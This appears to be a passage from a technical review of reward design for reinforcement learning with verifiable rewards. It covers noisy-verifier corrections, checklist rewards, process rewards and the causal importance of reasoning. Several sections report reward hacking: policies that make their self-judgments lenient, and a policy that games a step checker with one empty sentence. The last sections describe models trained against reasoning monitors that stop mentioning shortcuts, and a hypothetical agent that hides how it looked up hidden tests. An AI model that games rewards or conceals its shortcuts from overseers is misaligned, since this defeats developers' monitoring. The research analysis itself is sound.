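With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, J is 0.6. An accepted response now scores 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and a rejected one scores −0.1 / 0.6, or about −0.17. The verifier accepts 70% of correct responses, so their average score is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong responses, so their average is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0. A perfect verifier would give the same averages.

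The corrected scores are right only on average. A wrong response that the verifier accepts now earns 1.5 instead of 1, so the error on that response is larger. These errors grow as J shrinks. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, accepted responses score 6 and rejected ones −4, so it takes a great many rollouts to average out the noise.

GRPO also cancels the correction if it is applied before the scores are normalized. Normalization turns scores of 1.5 and −0.17 into the same advantages as 1 and 0, just as it does with *DAPO*'s +1 and −1. The correction therefore has to be applied after normalization, as Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues do, or the normalization has to change.

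*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) changes the normalization. The method first corrects the rewards, then subtracts the group average and divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect verifier's rewards would have. To calculate this estimate, it subtracts the variance contributed by the verifier's errors from the variance of the corrected rewards. In the example, with half the responses correct, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.67. Subtracting the 0.42 contributed by errors leaves 0.25, the variance under a perfect verifier. The average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses then rises from 1.22 back to 2.00.

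Most of the experiments use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When the same two error rates apply to every prompt, as they do in these experiments, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, so it adds no information about which responses are right. It increases the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and a developer could get the same balance by weakening the penalty.

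This may still help, since with such a penalty a low J lowers the accuracy at which training settles. El Mansouri and colleagues trained two small models on GSM8K with two real reward models as verifiers, and the correction improved all four combinations by 2.3 to 6.7 points. With artificial errors, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B sometimes beat the same model trained on perfect rewards, in one case scoring 71.0% against 65.7%. They suggest that the correction acts as regularization. A simpler possibility is that the stronger reward term suited this model better, in which case it would also have helped the run with perfect rewards.

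One of their comparisons also gives a rough idea of the noise between runs. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with ordinary GRPO, and again with the backward correction followed by ordinary normalization. By their algebra, the two methods are the same, but the scores were 76.5% and 72.8%. The full correction scored 79.1%, so its gain over ordinary GRPO is smaller than the gap between two runs that should have matched.

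The formula also needs the reward model's error rates. To estimate them, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems, changed the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted the model's mistakes. Even with 747 correct and 747 wrong answers, their theory guarantees the correction factor only to within about 18% to 24%. A policy's own wrong answers may also be harder to spot than answers with a changed number.

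Cai and colleagues' forward correction avoids part of this problem because it requires only the false negative rate, ρ⁻. It gives accepted responses a weight of ρ⁻ and rejected ones a weight of ρ⁻ − 1, so that the expected update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier. With ρ⁻ = 0.3, the weights are +0.3 and −0.7. Correct responses then have an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. With a false positive rate of 0.1, wrong responses average 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6. The false positive rate affects the size of this gap but not the weights. The weights aren't divided by J, so they stay small when the verifier is poor, and Cai and colleagues found this version more stable under heavy noise.

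To estimate the false negative rate during training, Gupta and Joshi send about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small language model. Suppose the rule accepts 400 of 1,000 rollouts, all of them correct, and the model finds 12 correct answers among 60 of the 600 rejections. That implies the rule wrongly rejected about 120 of 520 correct answers, a rate of 23%. TinyV would have rechecked all 600 rejections, which takes ten times as many model calls, but it would also have identified which answers to reward. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, their method gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule, about the same as TinyV's gain.

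Both formulas assume that the verifier's errors are random. Suppose the average error rates are still 0.1 and 0.3, but one kind of wrong response always passes. The backward correction gives that kind a reward of 1.5 every time, while correct responses average 1, so the policy still gets a higher reward for producing the wrong response.

Some departures from the assumption seem tolerable. In a test where the false negatives depended on the answer's format, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. But when Zhu and Kang used a model's own mistakes as the answer key, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates, because an average rate doesn't identify which wrong answer earns the reward on each question. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either formula against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger.

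### Grading an answer with a checklist

Some tasks have no single answer to recheck. A prompt might ask for exactly three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel", and a response can meet only some of these requirements. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes Soft-RLVR, a method that gives partial credit in such cases. Before training, a language model turns each prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions. During training, a judging model answers these questions for each response, and the reward is the share of items it marks as met. A response with three bullet points about Paris that uses the word "travel" would get 2/3.

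Averaging the judge's verdicts on individual items gives a less noisy reward than one overall verdict if the judge's mistakes on different items are independent, because they partly cancel. But a response that fails the task can still receive most of the reward. Dash and colleagues prove a theorem about this trade-off, taking the ideal reward to be 1 if a response meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They use mean squared error to measure how far each judge's update is from the ideal update.

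For a response that meets every requirement, the checklist is at least as good if the judge recognizes a met item as often as a holistic judge, which gives one verdict on the whole response, recognizes a fully correct response. For a response that fails at least one requirement, the theorem guarantees an improvement if

$$\bigl(1-q' + (p'+q'-1)\,\Delta\bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \;\le\; 1-q.$$

Here K is the number of items and Δ is the share of them that the response actually meets. The judge correctly marks a share p′ of the met items and a share q′ of the unmet ones. On the right, 1 − q is the holistic judge's false positive rate. The expression in brackets is the checklist's average reward for this response. The ideal reward is 0, so the square of this average is the error from partial credit. The judge's randomness adds at most 1/(4K).

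Take a checklist of four items and a judge that is right about each item 95% of the time. A response that misses one item gets an average reward of 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725. Its square is 0.526, and adding 1/16 gives 0.588. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only if the holistic judge wrongly accepts at least about 59% of such responses. For a response that misses three items, the average reward is 0.275 and the threshold is about 14%. (These thresholds assume the largest possible randomness. The actual variance of a judge that is right 95% of the time brings them down to about 54% and 9%.)

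So the checklist does worst on near misses, and a longer checklist doesn't help. If a response misses one of eight items, the threshold rises to 73%, because it now earns nearly full credit.

The theorem counts any reward for an incomplete response as an error. This overstates the harm of partial credit in training, because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, a perfect pass-or-fail judge gives each an advantage of 0, while the checklist still gives higher advantages to those that came closest.

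### Results on following instructions

Dash and colleagues tested the method on instructions that a program can check, so they could compare the checklist with a perfect verifier. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, for 500 steps and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with constraints on length, keywords and format.

| Reward during training | IFEval |
|---|---|
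| No training | 73.9% |
| Checklist, 20-billion-parameter judge | 84.2% |
| Holistic verdict, same judge | 80.8% |
| Checklist, 120-billion-parameter judge | 85.0% |
| Holistic verdict, same judge | 85.6% |
| Rule-based checker | 88.9% |

The checklist helped the weaker judge by 3.4 points and did not help the stronger one, which fits the idea that averaging is most useful when single verdicts are noisy. Dash and colleagues also found that the smaller model, as a holistic judge, recognized only 48% of the responses that met every constraint, but with the checklist it recognized 87% of the individual constraints that a response met. Its false positive rate fell much less, from 34% of failing responses to 28% of unmet constraints.

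The theorem explains the benefit better for correct responses than for incorrect ones. At the smaller judge's measured rates, the guarantee applies to a response that meets one of two constraints only if the holistic false positive rate is at least 46%, but the average rate was 34%.

The quality of the checklist mattered as much as the quality of the judge. After 200 steps with the smaller judge, the policy scored 82.4% with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1 and 75.1% with checklists written by the untrained policy. With the true constraints as the checklist, it scored 85.9%. A generated checklist can leave out a requirement or add one that isn't in the prompt, such as that the response be engaging.

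The training prompts used the same 25 types of constraint as IFEval, so the experiment provides little evidence about essays or advice, where it is harder to list what a good response must do. The average also doesn't show which item failed, whereas separate rewards for each item would.

### When the policy judges itself

Running a second model as the judge takes a lot of compute, so Dash and colleagues also let the policy judge its own responses, in a version called Soft-SVeRL. Without safeguards, the policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, although its measured reward improved. The same parameters produce both the responses and the verdicts, so an update can raise the reward by making the verdicts more lenient. Eventually the model answers "yes" to nearly every item, and the reward no longer separates good responses from bad.

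Dash and colleagues added several safeguards. The model votes more than once on each item to reduce chance errors. It also trains as a judge on examples with known labels, and on its own recent responses where the votes were clear enough to serve as labels. A further penalty discourages "yes" votes on responses that failed at least one item.

With labelled examples, three votes and a strong penalty, the policy reached 74.8% after 100 steps. A weaker penalty gave 75.6%, adding the policy's own responses gave 76.3%, and eight votes gave 77.0%, a gain of 3.1 points. The gain was more than 10 points with a separate judge and longer training. These runs were much shorter than the one that collapsed, so they don't show that the safeguards would keep working for 400 steps. The method also still needs labelled examples from another source.

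Judge quality was a problem even when the judge and the policy did not share parameters. With the untrained policy as a fixed judge and checklists from DeepSeek-R1, the IFEval score stayed at 73.8% after training.

### Graded scores within binary limits

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) combine a rule's verdict with a reward model's graded score in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, which deals with mathematics, where a rule can catch most wrong answers. They first tested both on 750 responses to the HardVerify-Math problems. The best rule accepted 68% of correct answers and no wrong ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 92% of correct answers at a lenient threshold, but also 46% of wrong ones. At the strictest threshold they tried, it accepted 18% of wrong answers. El Mansouri and colleagues had estimated the same model's false positive rate at 2% from altered answers to easier problems.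 A correction formula using that estimate would have been badly wrong on the HardVerify-Math responses.

Their method, HERO, lets the rule sort a group's rollouts into accepted and rejected, and uses the reward model only to rank the rollouts on each side. Within each side, let x be the reward model's score rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha x & \text{if the rule rejects,}\\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta x & \text{if the rule accepts.}\end{cases}$$

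With α and β both at 0.05, rejected rollouts score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Even if the reward model rates a rejected rollout highly, its total score stays below that of any accepted one.

This limit also preserves the rule's mistakes. In the earlier example with answers 5, 6, 7 and "five", the rule accepts only the first. If the reward model correctly ranks "five" highest among the other three, "five" gets a reward of 0.05 instead of 0, and its advantage rises from −0.50 to about −0.39. Because the advantage is still negative, the update still discourages a correct answer.

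The method makes a bigger difference when the rule scores every rollout the same. Suppose the rule rejects all four rollouts and the reward model's scores are evenly spaced. The rewards are −0.05, −0.017, 0.017 and 0.05. They differ very little, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is also small, so the advantages are −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. On such prompts, the reward model alone determines the update, which is of normal size even when α is small.

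Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems whose answers a rule can easily check. The first column gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers. The second gives the average on two benchmarks with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o graded.

| Reward during training | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Rule alone | 58.3% | 57.1% |
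| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

The gains were smaller for a weaker base model, at 2.5 and 2.3 points over the rule alone. On the Qwen model, ranking only the rejected rollouts raised accuracy on HardVerify-Math from 62.2% to 68.4%, ranking only the accepted ones raised it to 65.2%, and ranking both raised it to 73.2%.

HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores are more spread out. Tao and colleagues attribute a 3.8-point gain on HardVerify-Math to this weight. But standard GRPO would cancel the weight when it divides by the standard deviation, just as it cancels the backward correction. Unless their training code leaves out that division, the gain is due to chance, which could easily produce a difference of that size on 250 problems.

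Tao and colleagues also used HERO to train on 2,000 problems whose answers are hard to check. HERO then scored 56.5% on the hard-to-check benchmarks, almost 10 points less than after training on the easy-to-check problems. They explain that the rule rarely accepts an answer in the hard-to-check set, so many groups have no accepted rollout and only the reward model's scores distinguish one rollout from another.

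## Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Even a perfectly accurate correctness score gives full marks to a right answer reached by luck. A process score is meant to catch such cases. Researchers were studying the idea before the term RLVR existed. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that labels on individual steps produced better reward models than labels on whole solutions, at every amount of training data it tested. But "good reasoning" can mean several things, and a score that measures one may miss the others.

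### Four properties of written reasoning

Reasoning is valid if every step follows from the question and the steps before it. It is sufficient if a reader can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It is causally important if the model's answer depends on it, so that cutting the reasoning short would change the answer. Reasoning can also read well, with clear sentences and confident transitions.

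Suppose a prompt asks for 15% of 80, and the policy answers 12. The table gives five kinds of reasoning that could come before this answer.

| Reasoning | Valid | Sufficient | Causal | Reads well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10% of 80 is 8, and half of that is 4. Add them." The model needs these steps. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same words, from a model that would have answered 12 without them | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
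| "8, 4", a note that the model uses to reach its answer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "10% of 80 is 9, and 5% is 3. Add them." The model adds them. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Turn the percentage into a decimal and multiply." The model already knew the answer. | Yes | No | No | Yes |

An outcome reward gives all five rows a 1. The first two rows contain the same text, so a judge that only reads the text must give them the same score. Measuring causal importance requires an experiment on the model, such as cutting off its reasoning and asking for the answer early. In the fourth row, two mistakes cancel out, and a reader who follows the steps also gets 12.

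### Right answers without a derivation

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with an outcome reward and collected four responses to each of 170 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated a list of flaws, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics checked the responses and refined the list into six categories.

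| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crosses out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests three cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writes the right value after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
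| Outcome irrelevance | Gets the sign of x wrong when the question asks for its absolute value | 15 |

A Miracle Step is a more serious flaw than a missing check that x isn't 0. The missing check leaves a gap in an otherwise usable argument, while a solution with a Miracle Step may contain no argument for its answer.

Some of the flaws are hard to spot. In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2, then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model reversed the moves in the right order but counted each move as a whole round, so it stopped after undoing only two rounds. Its answer of (−7, −1) is still right, because two rounds always bring a point back to where it was. The solution is neatly laid out and each move is calculated correctly, so a judge that checks only the arithmetic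 would pass it.

The researchers suspect that Miracle Steps come from memorized answers. When they made the model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates in 83% of the Miracle Steps cases and 63% of the other flawed cases. This is a correlation, and 64 candidates is a lenient threshold, but the result is consistent with the model recalling answers it can't derive.

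To discourage these flaws, the researchers replaced the outcome reward with a Rubric Reward Model. Gemini first writes a ten-point marking scheme for each problem, which must accept any valid method and require explicit links between steps. A 4-billion-parameter model then learns to apply such schemes, and its mark out of ten, divided by ten, becomes the reward. This model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.693 at detecting flawed solutions with right answers, compared with 0.381 for an existing step-scoring model and 0.549 for Qwen3-4B prompted with the list of flaws. Still, 17.6% of the solutions that received full marks were flawed.

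To measure the effect of training, the researchers used Verified Pass@1024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, it was 26.7% with the outcome reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward. Ordinary Pass@1024, which ignores the reasoning, was about 58% and 84%, so the rubric also helped the policy find right answers. Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113.

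Mistakes that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the new solutions were longer and included more checking. On the reflection problem, the rubric-trained model found that two rounds cancel out and derived the answer properly, but then made a mistake in an unnecessary check.

Comparison with human markers suggests that Gemini didn't favor the rubric-trained policy, even though it wrote the marking schemes, supplied the scores for training the reward model and judged the final solutions. Gemini wrongly faulted 17% of sound solutions and missed 3% of flawed ones, and it was about equally strict with both policies. But the human marks show a smaller benefit than the headline figures. People found flawed reasoning in 152 of 403 right answers from the outcome-trained policy (38%) and in 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained one (33%). By this count, the rubric reward changed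 the kinds of flaw more than their frequency.

Larger models of the time had the same problem. The researchers picked 32 questions on which their outcome-trained model used flawed reasoning every time it got the right answer. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 also came from flawed reasoning. The questions were chosen because they tend to elicit flawed reasoning, so these rates would be too high for ordinary problems.

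### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A marking scheme can't tell whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a paper at ICML 2026. They cut the reasoning off after each token and ask the model how likely its final answer is at that point. If T is the number of tokens in the reasoning and p_k is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

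$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares the probability of giving the answer after k tokens with the probability after all of them. Suppose the probability is 0.2 throughout the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 throughout the second half. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence between 0.2 and 0.9 is about 0.40, so the average over the whole text is about 0.20. If the probability had been 0.9 from the start, the score would be 0.

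Because of the averaging, the score depends on where in the reasoning the decisive step comes. If a model takes that step in the first tenth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it, the score in this example drops to 0.04. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model had its answer before it began reasoning.

To score sufficiency, Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the reasoning and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, supply it, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if the two replies match and 0 otherwise. Neither reply has to be correct, so reasoning that points clearly to a wrong answer can also score 1. A low score is more informative than a high one, because it means a capable model couldn't recover the answer from the reasoning alone.

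When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with an outcome reward on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics task, the causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 and the sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On a task of rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, for example, accuracy could rise while the reasoning shrank to a restatement of the instructions.

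To test whether the policy needed its reasoning, they retrained it on the same tasks and made it answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the version without reasoning was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the version with reasoning was 18 points more accurate. This second experiment is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on where in the text the decisive step falls.

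Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where training added more than 50 points of accuracy. Reasoning also tended to stay clear on tasks where it was clear before training, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between sufficiency before and after.

Two remedies worked. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few good examples before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both been close to 0, the researchers used 64 explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini and left the final answers out of the training target. After reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency reached about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also rose from about 0.3 to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets of examples.

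The second remedy was to add one of the two scores to the outcome reward. Raising either score generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. The best weight was 1.0. When the sufficiency score is added at that weight, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning earns 1, the same as a right answer with insufficient reasoning.

A policy could also earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, since the second model would then have the question both times. To check for this, the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before scoring, and the improvement remained. A policy could raise the causal importance reward by putting filler before the decisive step, because that reward averages over the whole text.

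### The case for rewarding answers alone

Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their RLVR-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. They concluded that the base model already contains all the correct reasoning, and that RLVR only makes the model find it sooner. In response, Wen and colleagues argue that an outcome reward already favors sound reasoning.

Wen and colleagues object that this comparison counts lucky answers, which a base model produces often if given enough attempts. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, *DAPO*'s 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every K up to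 1,024. In their own training runs, reasoning began to improve early, and the improvement carried over to new problems.

Wen and colleagues' theorem assumes that α, the success rate of sound reasoning, is greater than β, the success rate of unsound reasoning. They also expect α to rise and β to fall during training, which would strengthen the effect over time, but the theorem does not prove that these changes will happen.

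The results on causal importance show where the assumption about α and β becomes weak. If a model can answer without its reasoning, it will be right about equally often with sound or unsound reasoning, so α and β are nearly equal. In the earlier example, raising β from 0.3 to 0.85 shrinks the average advantage of sound reasoning from +0.72 to +0.09, and that of unsound reasoning from −0.48 to −0.06. Memorized answers have the same effect, because they let a flawed solution end with the correct answer.

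This also explains why the studies can all be right. Wen and colleagues find that an outcome-trained model reasons better than its base model, while the Miracle Steps study compares an outcome-trained model with one trained on marking schemes and finds that many flaws remain. An outcome reward can improve reasoning where a task requires it and still leave a third of correct answers supported by faulty reasoning. None of this directly addresses sufficiency, because the theorem only distinguishes correct reasoning from incorrect.

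### Confidence, relevance and coherence

In *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) score the reasoning as a whole on three dimensions. Their Dimension-level Reward Model doesn't need a reference answer or a way to split the text into steps.

The confidence score is the average log-probability that the policy gave to the tokens in its reasoning plus the total log-probability that it gave to the tokens in its answer. Averaging avoids penalizing long reasoning, but the total favors short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer contributes −0.11 and a ten-token answer −1.05. The score doesn't measure calibration, since it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

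A separate 8-billion-parameter model scores relevance, which is how well the reasoning follows from the question, relates to any supplied documents, and supports the answer. The method ranks the rollouts on each of these three criteria and combines the ranks.

The coherence score comes from a 70-billion-parameter reward model that rates the text's logical consistency, fluency and overall quality, so it combines validity and style in a single number.

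The method normalizes each of the three scores within the group of rollouts, then adds them with weights of 0.1 for confidence, 0.2 for relevance and 0.7 for coherence. Wang and colleagues chose these weights by trying many combinations on validation data. To test the combined score, they had three models answer questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark about choosing the best of several responses. For each question, they kept the model's response whose reasoning scored highest and checked its answer.

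| Selection by | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.17% | 63.46% | 84.87% |
| Confidence | 65.44% | 63.10% | 83.20% |
| Relevance | 72.32% | 66.76% | 85.10% |
| Coherence | 78.55% | 76.35% | 85.54% |
| All three, equal weights | 77.45% | 75.11% | 85.01% |
| All three, weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 | 78.57% | 76.16% | 85.65% |

Coherence alone does almost as well as the weighted sum, and slightly better on the second model. Confidence alone does worse than choosing at random on all three models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the dimensions complement each other, but the weighted sum differs from coherence alone by only 0.02, −0.19 and 0.11 points, which gives little support for that. Most of the benefit comes from one large reward model, nearly nine times the size of the models it scores. This reward model may also recognize which answer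 is right, since the reasoning usually reveals the answer it will reach.

They then used the scores to train the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each question and training the model to prefer the former. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 8.8 points on mathematics problems, 8.7 on questions that require several documents and 7.1 on predicting what code does. The gains on mathematics and code are interesting because the training questions came from RewardBench 2.

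This training also beat a version labeled RLVR, which again used DPO on a fixed set of responses but paired a random right answer with a random wrong one. The comparison is therefore between the most extreme pairs by one measure and random pairs by another. It provides little evidence about ordinary RLVR, where the policy keeps generating new rollouts. The gains could also come from the larger judge, since its scores carry information about what makes a response good.

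### Process, outcome and mixed rewards

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reward in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, which comes with worked solutions. Their process reward compares the calculations in a response with those in the worked solution and returns the share of steps that match. They also penalized responses with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the solution. The process reward checks individual steps but gives one number for the whole response, so it is graded but not dense.

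The mixed rewards are weighted sums of this number and the usual 1 or 0 for the answer. The accuracy column covers all 1,319 test questions, and the last two columns cover 45 of them.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Steps that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 56% | 79% |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% | 84% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% | – | – |
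| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% | – | – |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% | 77% |

Accuracy was 10 points higher with process rewards than with the outcome reward. Process rewards also used more information, because they drew on every intermediate result in the worked solutions, while the outcome reward used only the last one. The "process only" reward covers correctness too, since the last calculation in a worked solution usually gives the answer.

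The policy that got the most answers right had the least valid reasoning. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that process-only training produced more valid steps, but their results table shows the opposite. When GPT-4o labelled the errors, it often found contradictions in the process-only solutions, which were also much longer than the reference solutions. A policy can earn the process reward for matching calculations even if the text around them is incoherent. Adding a small outcome reward seems to have helped, as the 90/10 mixture reached 60% valid reasoning. With 45 questions, the gap between 22% and 40% could be chance, but the gap between 22% and 60% is harder to attribute to chance.

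The 10/90 mixture scored 4.5 points lower than the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues think the two signals conflicted. This is possible, but the other mixtures showed no such conflict, and each result comes from a single run. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, two runs of a similar-sized model that should have matched differed by 3.7 points, so the 4.5-point drop needs to be replicated before anyone tries to explain it. The same caution applies, less strongly, to the 10-point gap.

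*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that mixing process and outcome rewards worked better. Its model decides which specialist agents to call before it reaches a clinical conclusion, and the process reward scores those calls. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, outcome-only training left the accuracy of the calls at 0.082, slightly below the untrained model's 0.105. The mixed reward raised it to 0.455, while the accuracy of the conclusions held steady at 0.732. In four of six combinations of model size and agent set-up, the mixed reward gave more accurate conclusions than the outcome reward. So a model can follow the intended procedure far more often without its conclusions becoming less accurate, but the outcome reward alone didn't encourage this because it didn't score the calls.

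### When a process score rewards wording

Both of those process rewards check something specific, either a calculation or a call to an agent. Most reasoning has no reference to check against, so developers use a process reward model, a network trained to score steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased and open to reward hacking because they are learned. Gupta and Joshi report in that paper that accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16% when a process reward model supplied the whole reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Some methods guard against this by counting process scores only in certain cases.

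In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using the score from the process reward model Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the only reward. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never rose above about 4%.

They then had the trained policy answer problems from AIME 2025, and rephrased its responses without changing the mathematics. If the policy had learned to reason better, the new wording should not change the reward. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, but rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, erasing 43% of the gain.

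The other 57% remained after rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, because with accuracy below 4%, most of those solutions must have been wrong. The policy may have learned other habits that rephrasing doesn't remove, such as writing elaborate calculations that don't help solve the problem. AIME problems were also far too hard for this policy, so it had few correct solutions to learn from. A stronger policy might have been able to earn the reward more easily through better reasoning.

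An audit on fixed responses would have missed the problem. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions, the scores of two 7-billion-parameter process reward models changed by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. One was a larger version of the Skywork model, and its size may have made it more robust. But the solutions also hadn't been optimized through training for wording that the reward model scores highly.

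The same audit did find failures in judging logic. The researchers swapped the question but kept the solution, so the reasoning answered a different problem. The Skywork model scored these solutions much lower, but the other model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, mostly kept its scores high.

Training against the Qwen model failed in a different way. That model checks each step for errors, and the researchers used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole response. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", and stop. The sentence contains no mistakes, so its reasoning is technically valid. A validity score therefore needs to be combined with a score for sufficiency or correctness. Otherwise, the policy can maximize its reward by making no claims that could be wrong.

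Step checkers are getting better and cheaper to train. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a checker to reason about a solution, mark each step, and then judge the final outcome. The checker is rewarded only for its verdict on the outcome. If marking the steps carefully leads to better verdicts, this reward should improve both, much as Wen and colleagues argue for policies. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter checker reached an F1 score of 85.2 on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked where the reasoning goes wrong. It beat every other trained step checker in the comparison, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 used as judges. But ProcessBench is a fixed set of solutions, and the rephrasing experiment suggests that such a checker should also be tested against a policy that trains on its scores.

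### When models stop mentioning their shortcuts

A process score can also make the reasoning less informative about what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which developers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed many of the remaining shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

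A policy can avoid such a penalty by not using the shortcut or by leaving it out of the written reasoning. The penalty encourages both because both remove the penalized text. Leaving the shortcut out of the reasoning may be easier to learn, especially if using it also helps the policy earn its outcome reward.

Under GRPO, a bonus of 1 for valid reasoning gives the same advantages as a penalty of 1 for invalid reasoning, so rewarding valid reasoning is no safer than punishing bad reasoning. The effect depends on which text scores higher. Suppose the policy remembers the answer to a competition problem. In one rollout it says so and admits that it can't derive the answer, while in another it writes a plausible derivation instead. A marking scheme that penalizes Miracle Steps gives the second rollout a higher score. If the derivation is correct, the policy learns to write good proofs but also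 to leave out where the answer came from.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the reasoning is for. A student or mathematician who wants a proof can check it, and a valid proof is useful however the model found the answer. But a developer who reads the reasoning to check whether a coding agent looked up the hidden tests needs an accurate account of what the agent did. For this purpose, a valid argument written afterwards is worse than an obvious gap, because a gap gives the developer a reason to investigate.

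Rewards for causal importance and sufficiency come closer to what the developer needs, since they favor reasoning that the model uses and that others can follow. They still don't guarantee disclosure. An agent could look up the hidden tests, write an argument for code that passes them, and rely on that argument to write the code. The code would depend on the argument, and the argument would be enough to reproduce the code, but it wouldn't mention the tests.

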